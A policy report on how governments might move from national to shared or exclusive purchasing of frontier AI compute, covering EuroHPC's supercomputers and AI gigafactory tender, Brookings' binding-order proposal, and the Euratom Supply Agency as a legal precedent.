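# Moving from national to shared purchasing of frontier AI compute

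## What shared purchasing of AI compute means

Shared purchasing of AI compute means that several governments obtain compute through a common body, the shared buyer, instead of each buying its own. Compute is the capacity to train and run AI systems, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier compute is the amount needed to train the most capable models of the day or to serve them to large numbers of people. European governments already share scientific supercomputers, but no group of governments has handed its purchases of frontier compute to a shared buyer, and nobody appears to have published a complete plan for doing so. Anyone judging the idea has to rely on partial proposals and on older shared regimes for goods such as nuclear fuel and vaccines.

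### Chips, data centres and their buyers

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the best-known designer is the American company Nvidia. A single chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. To train a model, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. One chip would need centuries to do this for a frontier model, so developers divide the work among many thousands of linked chips.

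The finished model then needs chips for every answer it produces. Extra computation at this stage can also help a model solve harder problems (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). The chips need electricity, cooling, and networks fast enough for them to work as one machine, all of which a data centre supplies. By December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts of power (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *The Compute Coalition*).

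Chips differ so much in speed that analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it gives only a rough idea of useful capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI at the end of 2025, 1.58 million by Google DeepMind and 1.19 million by Anthropic. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million). A developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. But OpenAI used only about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest to serve around a billion users. A group of governments that bought enough chips to train a frontier model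 might still lack the chips to offer it to their populations.

Private companies buy most AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their capital spending reached $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Public programmes are tiny by comparison. Nagar and Eaves calculate that the US pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government machines and donated cloud credits, amounts to roughly 5,000 H100s. OpenAI was using about 350 times as much at the end of 2025. China's government has gone further, with a national computing network and more than 30 city computing centres, but it intends them for firms as well as universities.

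Epoch AI thinks frontier developers probably use a minority of the world's AI compute. The five it follows used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by then, which it puts at roughly 3% of the world's stock, implying a total of around 22 million. The same kinds of chip also run search features and other everyday products. A rule about frontier compute would therefore have to specify which purchases count, and could not do so by chip model alone.

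### Which countries have it

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), which has the newest split by country, finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing. It reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU's share of high-performance AI compute below 5% in 2025, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise, assumes about 5% for Europe now. That leaves perhaps an eighth for all other countries combined, although these numbers come from different counts and do not strictly add up.

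China's share of AI compute depends heavily on how it is measured. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031 puts the share at about 11% by electrical power and about 5% by chip performance, using Epoch AI ownership data that excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but claims only to have the right order of magnitude. If a treaty gave votes or machine time in proportion to the compute each member contributed, counting chips would give China nearly twice the weight that counting performance would.

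Counting the biggest sites would not settle the matter either. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres, three of them in China, represent only about 27% of deployed AI compute, based on an Epoch count that includes sites still under construction. A country's share can also shrink quickly, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a country that buys the same amount every year sees its share of new sales fall to two-fifths of its previous level within twelve months.

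### Five rights over compute

These counts tie compute to a country in different ways. Customs data record where chips arrive, while ownership data record which company bought them, wherever it builds. Location and ownership can differ greatly across the wider AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but operations on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its firms and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection establishes government control.

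"National compute" can thus mean paying for chips, owning them, hosting them, using them, or being able to switch them off. A single data centre could split these five rights among five countries. Country A pays for it out of an aid budget. A company from Country B owns the chips. Country C hosts the data centre and has promised by treaty not to interfere with it. Researchers in Country D have booked all the machine time. Country E controls a licence the chips need to keep working. Each country could count the data centre as national compute, though each has only one of the five rights. Country C could still break its promise and cut the power, which is why it is so hard to prevent a host state, the country where shared chips are located, from being able to switch them off.

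Real arrangements are nearly as complicated. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many large systems are available remotely, so the country that hosts a machine may not be the country that uses it. The Chinese company ByteDance, for instance, has used 36,000 advanced GPUs in Malaysia through a cloud partner, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Late in 2026 the US government imposed tight restrictions on China's access to data centres abroad, as Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground*. These restrictions are legal, but they affect a user who loses access much as a remote off-switch would, and the state that imposes them need not own or host any of the chips.

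A shared purchase determines who pays for the chips and usually who owns them. Members need separate terms for where the chips are located, who gets time on them and who may shut them down. Without those terms, a pool could own its chips outright and still depend entirely on the goodwill of one host state.

### From separate to exclusive purchasing

Governments can combine their buying to very different degrees. The table sets out the steps and how far each has got.

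| Step | What governments do | May a member still buy alone? | Position today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate purchases | Each negotiates its own contract | Yes | The usual practice |
| Coordinated tenders | They align timing, specifications and terms, then sign separate contracts | Yes | An option for regional blocs, which mostly do not take it |
| Joint procurement | They buy under one tender or contract, whoever owns the goods afterwards | Yes | Europe pools its buying of supercomputers; for frontier compute, only proposals |
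| Common ownership | A common body holds title to the chips | Yes | Proposals only, for frontier compute |
| Exclusive purchasing | Members may obtain a defined class of compute only through the shared buyer | No | Not in force anywhere for frontier compute |

Christoph (2026) observes in *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* that the members of ASEAN, the African Union and the Gulf Cooperation Council could pool their purchases but mostly negotiate separately with the same suppliers. He cites the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's common supercomputing body, as an example of existing pooling.

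The steps are less strictly ordered than a table suggests. After joint procurement, each government can still take its own chips home. The same is true of exclusive purchasing, which restricts where members may buy but not who owns the chips afterwards. The main change comes between the fourth step and the fifth. Through the fourth step, a government that dislikes the shared buyer's price, or its place in the queue, can buy directly from Nvidia or a cloud company. Exclusivity removes that option, but it has little effect unless it also covers companies. Five American firms own 71% of the world's AI compute, so a rule that bound only finance ministries would leave most purchases unchanged.

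### Different aims, different designs

Shared purchasing appeals to small states because it gives them scale. Christoph argues that where one country's demand is too small to interest suppliers, pooled procurement or shared facilities can reach a size at which they will negotiate. Joint procurement is enough for this, and members can keep the right to buy alone. But the bargaining case looks weaker in a shortage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026, and a supplier that can sell everything it makes has little reason to give discounts. Twenty public programmes the size of the American pilot would add up to some 100,000 H100s, about 6% of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Delays could also cancel out any saving. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, each year of delay costs a typical 100-megawatt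 commercial data centre in the US about 5.5% of its life-cycle value. A public research centre does not lose revenue in the same way, but its chips age just as fast.

Some governments want independence more than a better price. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that mid-sized economies must otherwise depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind, and that together they could assemble enough compute to build their own frontier models. French President Emmanuel Macron has similarly invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. A cheaper joint contract with an American cloud company would not make these governments more independent. For that, they would need to own the compute jointly, host it within the group, and control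 who can shut it down. Even then, they would still need the next generation of chips from the same few designers.

Fair access is about who gets machine time. Nagar and Eaves point out that universities cannot afford leading chips, and CNAS warns that rising prices may shut out more researchers. A pool meant to make access fair needs good allocation rules but may not need to own hardware. It could hand out cloud credits instead, as the American pilot partly does.

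Slowing a race between developers would demand the most of shared purchasing. The largest buyers would have to join, along with their companies, and members would have to buy only through the arrangement, because any member that could still order chips privately could still race. A pool of mid-sized states cannot do this while 72% of the compute goes to the United States. It might even add a competitor, since Abecassis and colleagues hope their partnership will reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition of democracies to outcompete authoritarian states, though they say they want to shift relative progress, not speed up the overall buildout. For now, the supply of chips limits how much any of these groups could add to the total. Europe 2031 argues that, with production close to its maximum, more compute in Europe would mostly mean less elsewhere.

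Safer development depends mainly on the rights to use chips and to switch them off. A shared buyer could make testing or monitoring a condition of computing time, and withdraw that time from a member that refused. Governments could also seek such powers without buying compute together, through joint control. Countries and companies would then still buy and own their compute, but it would be subject to common rules, inspection or shut-down powers.

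## How governments buy AI compute together today

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg, is the closest existing model for a shared buyer of AI compute. It has bought supercomputers with groups of European governments for several years, and in July 2026 it opened a much larger joint purchase for AI. EuroHPC owns supercomputers such as LUMI in Finland, but at the new AI sites it will pay companies for machine time rather than own the chips.

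EuroHPC has legal personality and can acquire and sell property, according to EUmonitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*. It can therefore buy a machine itself, so no single government has to buy it on behalf of the others. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its governing board, according to a EuroHPC JU presentation. Some participating states, such as Norway, are outside the EU.

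### One machine, from call to computing time

The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, is a good example of a EuroHPC purchase. EuroHPC first invited countries to propose a host. Finland formed a consortium with other European countries and proposed its national computing centre, CSC. EuroHPC agreed to pay half the cost and the consortium paid the rest. EuroHPC then held the tender, signed the contract with the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and became the owner. CSC houses and runs the machine.

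*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, which replaced a 2018 regulation, is the current legal basis for such purchases. It makes the EU's share of the machine time proportional to its share of the cost. EuroHPC ordered LUMI under the earlier regulation, but the same principle governs its use. If the EU pays E out of a total cost C, it gets E/C of the time. LUMI's consortium divides the remainder by contribution, so a country that pays c gets (1 − E/C) × c/(C − E) of the time. This simplifies to c/C, so a euro from a national budget buys as much time as a euro from the EU.

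Suppose a machine like LUMI costs €200 million. The EU pays €100 million and gets half the computing time. A country that contributes €10 million of the consortium's €100 million gets 5% of the total time, equivalent to about 18 days a year on the full machine. With the same money, it could have bought a machine one-twentieth the size and used it all year. The shared machine is better for a calculation that needs thousands of processors at once, while the smaller one is better for a steady stream of modest jobs because the country doesn't have to wait for other users.

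A country can also get time on LUMI without having paid into the consortium. EuroHPC distributes the EU's half through access calls, which are open to researchers, companies and public bodies across Europe, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The national half follows the money and the EU half follows the applications. (Rules that divide capacity by need or by population are a separate subject.)

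### AI factories

EuroHPC says it has deployed 12 supercomputers. It also oversees 19 "AI factories", computing centres that offer AI hardware and free advice to start-ups and small firms, and 13 smaller "antennas" that provide similar support. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology policy, said in November 2026 that some of the factories were running while others were still under construction, according to DN's *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

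A factory can also open before its main machine arrives, so counting openings can overstate how much compute Europe has running. HammerHAI, in Germany, opened in April 2025 and gave users test access to AI hardware, but its own supercomputer was not due for delivery until the second quarter of 2026 and was to start work in the second half of that year, according to the news site BeBeez.

JUPITER, also in Germany, is the most powerful of the existing sites. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the official terms for the new AI sites, put its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using about 70 times as much compute at the end of 2025.

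### Gigafactories

An amendment to the EuroHPC regulation in January 2026 allowed EuroHPC to support "AI gigafactories", sites with at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as JUPITER. An initial, informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. The official call opened on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from up to seven winning projects, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

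| | Four medium projects | Three large projects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first, per project | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, if the next EU budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| National money | At least as much as the EU pays | At least as much as the EU pays |
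| Deadline for tenders | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The minimums add up to 220,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase and 600,000 after expansion. Much of the headline €30 billion is uncertain. The EU has firmly committed about €1 billion, which the states must at least match. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which governments have yet to agree. Private investors are supposed to provide the remaining €20 billion.

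Bidders may also find the upper limits on EU funding hard to reach. The EU will pay at most 17% of a project's spending on computing equipment, so a large project would have to buy about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. But EuroHPC estimates the investment for a whole gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. Even if a project spent €5 billion, all of it on equipment, it would receive at most €850 million.

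The companies and investors behind each project will pay to build and run it. The public buyers pay for a guaranteed block of machine time over five years, with payments starting only when the site is ready for use. EuroHPC describes the public side as an anchor customer, meaning an early, reliable buyer whose contract helps a project raise money from others. At the large sites, 60% of the time in the first contract will go to platforms where specialists can develop and train models, and 40% to ready-made AI services for users such as small firms and public administrations.

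The EU's 17% and matching national payments come to about a third of the equipment cost, but the price of machine time normally has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and profit as well. Public buyers will therefore probably get less than a third of the capacity, unless the states pay extra or the operators offer very large discounts. That would be fewer than 14,000 of a large site's first 40,000 H100-equivalents, well below the size of JUPITER.

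A government also cannot count on having the whole site for a big training run. The operator must make its best efforts to provide an undivided allocation for exceptionally heavy work, but only by mutual agreement. Governments that want to build a frontier model would need firmer rights than these.

Other customers may include the large American cloud companies. The project's lead organisation must be under European control and its core data must stay in the EU, but a cloud company that rents part of the site can run its own services there without meeting all of these conditions. Its users must still be screened, because screening covers the entire site. A public oversight body must approve access for users from outside the EU when there are security concerns. EuroHPC has chosen to regulate who uses the site rather than own it, so the public buyers will have to rely on inspection and contract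 terms for control.

### National money in a joint tender

Even in a joint procurement, a member state commits only to helping pay for a gigafactory on its own territory, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*. If no project there wins, the state owes nothing, though it may still buy computing time elsewhere. In a project that spans several countries, each host pays for its own site. Governments do not help judge the bids, and each decides how to use the computing time it has bought.

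Portugal has followed this pattern closely. It authorised spending of up to €200 million between 2027 and 2033 on computing time at a site that must be in Portugal and receive European funding, according to ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026). The government expects EuroHPC to match that sum in the first phase and total investment in the Portuguese part of the project to be about €4 billion. Public buyers would therefore cover around a tenth of the cost at first. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, so the site might be part of a cross-border project, but the Portuguese money would still buy computing time in Portugal.

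These rules make it easier for parliaments to approve the spending, because the money supports a local site. They also make one very large European cluster unlikely, because EuroHPC expects the seven projects to be in at least seven member states. A single site with the combined minimum capacity of all seven would hold 600,000 H100-equivalents. The guaranteed minimum for a large project is 100,000, and a project with several sites may put 75,000 at the main one and the rest elsewhere.

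### A slow start

By 26 November 2026, the tender for the large projects was still open and no gigafactory had a EuroHPC contract. The selection was once planned for the end of 2025 but is now unlikely before early 2027. The deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December and then, for the large projects, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The medium projects have until February.

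EuroHPC's official reason for delaying the medium projects was to give member states more time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for it so that they could arrange funding and contracts, and she hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The rules had originally required firm national commitments before the tender closed, and some governments apparently could not provide them in time.

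Demand also seems weak, though the evidence is thinner. On 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the first extension came after no bids had been submitted. That was three weeks before the deadline, and companies preparing a multibillion-euro tender have little reason to submit early. The comments of three participants in the process, reported second-hand in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, are more worrying. Industry experts in the same report say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, and they doubt that the later public money will arrive.

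The funding formula counts processors, memory, storage, networking and software as well as AI chips, but not buildings or electricity, so the experts are partly wrong when they also complain that public support covers only AI chips. They are also partly wrong that the tender requires a 50/50 split between training and using models. The split is between development platforms and ready-made services, applies only to the time that public buyers purchase from the medium projects, and can change in later contracts. Correcting these points doesn't resolve the shortage of private customers, who have to pay for most of each site.

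Some of the capacity might appear without any EU help. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to host a gigafactory, is already building its data centre near Prague and intends to operate it even if its bid fails, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. A EuroHPC contract would give public users a place in the data centre and might make it larger. But the data centre would probably exist without the contract, so its chips should not count in full as a result of joint procurement.

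### How the sums compare with company spending

The five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the figure for the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, and worldwide spending on data centres, including by governments, at almost $1 trillion.

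In the third quarter of 2026, the five companies were spending about $2.5 billion a day. The EU's firm commitment to gigafactories and the matching national money total €2 billion (roughly $2.3 billion), less than one day of that spending. The full €30 billion, most of it private and much of it uncertain, equals about two weeks of it. The public ambition has also shrunk. According to Brookings, the EU originally spoke of €20 billion for gigafactories and now plans up to €10 billion in EU and national funding.

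This comparison of spending is a little unfair, because company budgets also pay for land, buildings and much that has nothing to do with AI, while the public money only buys time on machines that others finance. Comparing chips avoids some of this problem. In their first phase, the seven projects together would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, rising to about a third after expansion. The first sites will probably not open before the middle of 2028, by which time OpenAI will presumably have far more chips.

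The programme would still matter to European researchers and firms, even if the leading American developers would not notice the difference. If the EU has about 5% of a world total of some 22 million H100-equivalents, it has around 1.1 million, though this is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different counts. The expanded gigafactories would add another 600,000, an increase of more than half. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

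### Does a joint order lower the price?

A large buyer normally gets a discount because it is cheaper to serve than many small ones, or because it can threaten to buy elsewhere. Both reasons are weak in the market for frontier chips. Suppliers already have customers that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, so a European order would not be unusually large. A joint order for the full minimum capacity of all seven gigafactories would equal less than 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A threat to buy elsewhere also has little effect during the present shortage.

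Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that IT equipment costs much the same around the world. This fits the view that governments have little power over chip prices, but does not prove it, since big customers may negotiate discounts that never appear in public data. The gigafactories will not provide direct evidence of governments' bargaining power, because EuroHPC is not ordering the chips. Each winning project will buy its own from whichever supplier it chooses, and only machine time will be bought jointly.

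Public buyers have some bargaining power with data centre operators, who must borrow heavily before they earn anything and can borrow more easily with a five-year government contract. EuroHPC has asked bidders to reflect this in their prices, with "exceptional volume discounts" of the kind that large, long-term customers receive. It will also compare bids by price per unit of computing performance, and that price may not rise when a site expands. The limit on price rises offers less protection than it appears to, because the market price of computation will fall anyway if chips keep improving. Whether EuroHPC gets the discounts depends on how many projects compete, which it cannot know until the tenders close.

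Governments also have to weigh any discount against the time that joint buying takes. The table compares the cost of delay with other losses over the life of the 100-megawatt American data centre in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
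| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

A joint order that cut server prices by as much as moderate tariffs raise them would gain about $172 million, assuming that price cuts and increases of the same size have roughly equal and opposite effects. An extra three months of negotiation between governments would cancel that gain, and the gigafactory selection has already slipped by more than a year.

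Pooling does not explain all of this delay, since a single government would also have needed permits, a budget and a tender. The model covers a commercial American data centre, and its builders warn that many of its assumptions are contestable and that its trends are more reliable than any single figure. Still, it fits the gigafactories better than LUMI, because private investors will lose revenue for every month that a gigafactory opens late. For them, a simple joint contract signed quickly would probably be worth more than a cheaper one signed a year later.

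### A place in the queue, and better terms

If time is so valuable, the main benefit of buying together might be earlier delivery. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactory projects, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The letters followed a trade deal between the EU and the United States. Portugal or Czechia would have struggled to obtain the same on its own, and this is probably the clearest case so far of European governments using their combined bargaining power with chip suppliers. But a letter of intent is usually not an order, and these would have to lead to reserved chips and delivery dates before anyone could say that Europe had moved up the queue.

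Construction and power supply can also delay a data centre. Suppliers typically deliver chips at the end of construction, and chips that arrive before the electricity does will sit in a warehouse. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that going from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Germany is the slowest of the ten countries they studied. EuroHPC gives its winners at most 18 months from signing the contract to opening the first phase. The first phases are small, at roughly 15 to 50 megawatts, but the limit favours projects that already have land, permits and power.

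A shared buyer can do little to speed up grid connections, because they are a national matter. Portugal's government has guaranteed its candidate site a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, according to ECO, which may do more to bring the opening date forward than any joint order could. A pool of governments can therefore move only as fast as its host country, and a pool that has to spread its sites across countries for political reasons may end up with some slow ones.

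Joint purchasing increases cluster size, but by less than it could. A large gigafactory will have at least four times JUPITER's capacity, which in principle allows much larger training runs. LUMI's members also gained access to a larger machine by sharing one instead of buying several small ones. In the gigafactory scheme, though, most of the scale comes from private investment, and the rules on national funding encourage more sites.

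Pooling has had its most visible effect on contract terms. A single EuroHPC tender sets the same conditions for every project that wants public money. Operators must keep core operations under EU jurisdiction, screen users, accept technical audits and, within four years of opening, run a software stack under European control. A small country making these demands alone might well have found no supplier willing to agree. Each condition also gives suppliers another reason not to bid, and nobody can tell whether EuroHPC has asked for too much until the bids arrive.

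### Binding promises to buy

Brookings proposes a larger and firmer version of the anchor-customer idea. Europe, Japan, South Korea and other "middle powers" would each commit a fixed share of their public purchasing in certain categories, for a certain period, to suppliers from within the group. Japanese and Korean firms could compete for European contracts, and European firms for Japanese and Korean ones. The paper's model is Airbus, which could raise money because its first customers had placed binding orders. Its warning example is Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and pilot projects but had little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for.

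The case for this approach rests on the size of existing budgets. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works every year, compared with the €10 billion of public money planned for gigafactories. Governments could redirect some of that spending without new taxes or common borrowing. But the €2 trillion includes roads, medicines and school meals, so it is a poor guide to how much they could redirect. Brookings mainly wants to apply the approach to AI in critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and robotics, where the identity of the supplier can matter more than price. Buying these systems would create demand for compute only indirectly.

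Even so, binding orders would address uncertain demand, which seems to be the gigafactory bidders' main worry. Only the first phase of public purchasing is firm, and a bank will not lend much against a second phase that depends on an unfinished EU budget. If hospitals, utilities and ministries had signed contracts to use the capacity, operators would have less reason to doubt demand. Those contracts would be hard to get, because governments that needed extra months to commit €100 million each would have to promise much more, jointly with Japan and South Korea. International procurement rules also limit discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings thinks security exceptions could get around these limits, but concedes that the exceptions don't cover every case.

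The paper suggests that the group buy advanced chips together and keep a strategic stock. The aim is independence rather than lower prices. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots and other physical systems, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which would all remain exposed to US government decisions. A reserve would keep the most important systems running for a while if deliveries stopped. It would also be expensive, because chips lose value quickly and would sit unused in storage. Keeping the reserve chips in use and ordering replacements early might give most of the protection at a lower cost.

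The United States would probably respond to a joint order. Brookings expects that Washington could attach licence conditions to advanced chips or use its security relationships to discourage countries from joining. But the American chip industry depends on European lithography machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory, which gives the group more bargaining power than its chip orders alone would. Brookings advises against using this power as a threat and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint.

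Members would share the resulting infrastructure on a principle of "contribution for access", under which those who provide money, technology, energy, data or purchasing commitments receive corresponding rights. The rule resembles LUMI's, but the accounting would be harder because contributions would not all be in money. Someone would have to decide how much machine time a power plant or a hospital dataset is worth.

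Both EuroHPC and Brookings would let governments also buy compute on their own. States that buy gigafactory time can still build national data centres, and Brookings would explicitly let participants pursue their own projects and work with American or Chinese firms, provided they do not divert shared assets or undermine the group's security.

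## Making the shared buyer the only buyer

An exclusive purchasing rule would bar governments from buying alone, which EuroHPC and Brookings allow. Its drafters would have to decide which chips or clusters it covers, whom it binds, what exceptions it allows, and how its threshold changes as chips and algorithms improve. Europe has had such a rule for nuclear fuel for more than sixty years. It gives one agency the sole legal right to sign supply contracts.

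### The Euratom Supply Agency

Six European countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. They wanted all users to have equal access to nuclear materials, partly because they expected uranium to be scarce. Chapter VI of their treaty, now part of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), created a Supply Agency supervised by the Commission, the Community's executive. The Agency has a right of option on nuclear materials produced in member states, so producers must offer it their output before using, transferring or storing it. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear materials from inside or outside the Community.

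On paper, the Agency works something like a clearing house. Users tell it how much material they need, for what purpose, when and at what price, and producers tell it what they can supply. The Agency informs all potential users of the offers and total demand, collects orders by a deadline, and announces the terms on which it can meet them. If supply falls short, it divides what is available in proportion to the orders. These duties apply directly to companies as well as governments.

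The treaty has several exceptions, and a rule for AI chips would probably need similar ones. The AI versions in the table are hypothetical.

| Exception in the Euratom Treaty | Possible version for AI | How it could weaken the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small quantities of the kind normally used in research (Article 74) | Small university clusters | Buyers split a large order into many small ones |
| Material that goes away for processing and comes back (Article 75) | Repairs and replacements | The replacement chips are much faster than the originals |
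| Direct contracts, for a renewable year, if the Agency cannot deliver in a reasonable time or at a reasonable price (Article 66) | Direct purchases when the shared buyer is late | In a shortage, almost every buyer qualifies |
| Producers' use of their own enriched uranium or plutonium, within their needs (Article 62) | Companies that design chips for their own data centres | Google carries on much as before |

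Article 105 also protects contracts that members or their companies signed with outsiders before the treaty took effect, provided they notified the Commission.

Article 66 would cause the most trouble for AI. The gigafactory selection has been delayed by more than a year, and most companies facing a delay like that would ask to buy directly. If the shared buyer refused, its members would fall behind, but if it agreed, the exclusive rule would lapse when chips were scarce and equal access mattered most. Euratom requires users to apply to the Commission, which must find that the Agency cannot deliver. This prevents buyers from exempting themselves but adds another delay.

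### What the monopoly did in practice

Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and the Agency soon stopped acting as a clearing house for most of it. The court judgment *Case 7/71* (1971) describes a simplified procedure for natural uranium, introduced by a 1960 regulation. Users negotiated directly with the supplier of their choice, within general conditions the Agency set, and then sent it the contract. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract itself. The Commission said a contract that skipped this step was void. France replied that the Agency had never used its power to object.

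The simplified procedure did not cover enriched uranium or plutonium, so the Agency had a part in every contract for them. Most of the supply came from the US government under a 1958 agreement with Euratom. According to France, the Americans wanted to know the user and purpose of each purchase, so the Agency never arranged a single contract for several users. The US conditions had apparently prevented the joint purchasing that the treaty was supposed to make possible.

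France eventually stopped using the Agency. Under the treaty, the Council, where member governments vote, was to either confirm Chapter VI after seven years or adopt new provisions. It had done neither when the seven years ran out at the end of 1964, and France decided that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, and plutonium from Canada and Italy, without involving the Agency. The Commission discovered these deals mainly through inquiries in 1968, and sued France in 1971.

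In December 1971 the Court of Justice ruled against France on the contracts. It held that the members had transferred real powers to the Community and could not get them back just because the Council had missed a review. It also held that a change in the market did not make the rules optional. The Court rejected a separate complaint about France's annual reports. France had to pay the legal costs, but the Court did not fine it or order it to return any material.

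The Court accepted that the Agency had not established a market price for enriched uranium and plutonium by balancing supply and demand, but found that the Agency's involvement, especially under the American agreement, had guaranteed users in different countries equal access. The Commission also claimed that the Agency had steadily improved the terms of supply, but France disputed this. The Agency thus seems to have been better at guaranteeing fair treatment than at buying in bulk. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) retains the simplified procedure alongside a centralised one.

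The precedent is encouraging in that the exclusive right survived a surplus, a missed review and open defiance by a large member. But it survived partly because it required so little of buyers. The precedent also offers little guidance for a shortage like the present one in AI chips, because uranium was abundant during the years the Court examined.

### Which compute to cover

American export controls offer the best-tested legal definitions of an advanced AI chip. They use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. The controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of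 area is high enough.

The US government added this density test in 2023, a year after the first version of the rule. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of restricted ones. A shared buyer would face the same problem, because any limit on individual chips gives suppliers a reason to design a product just below it.

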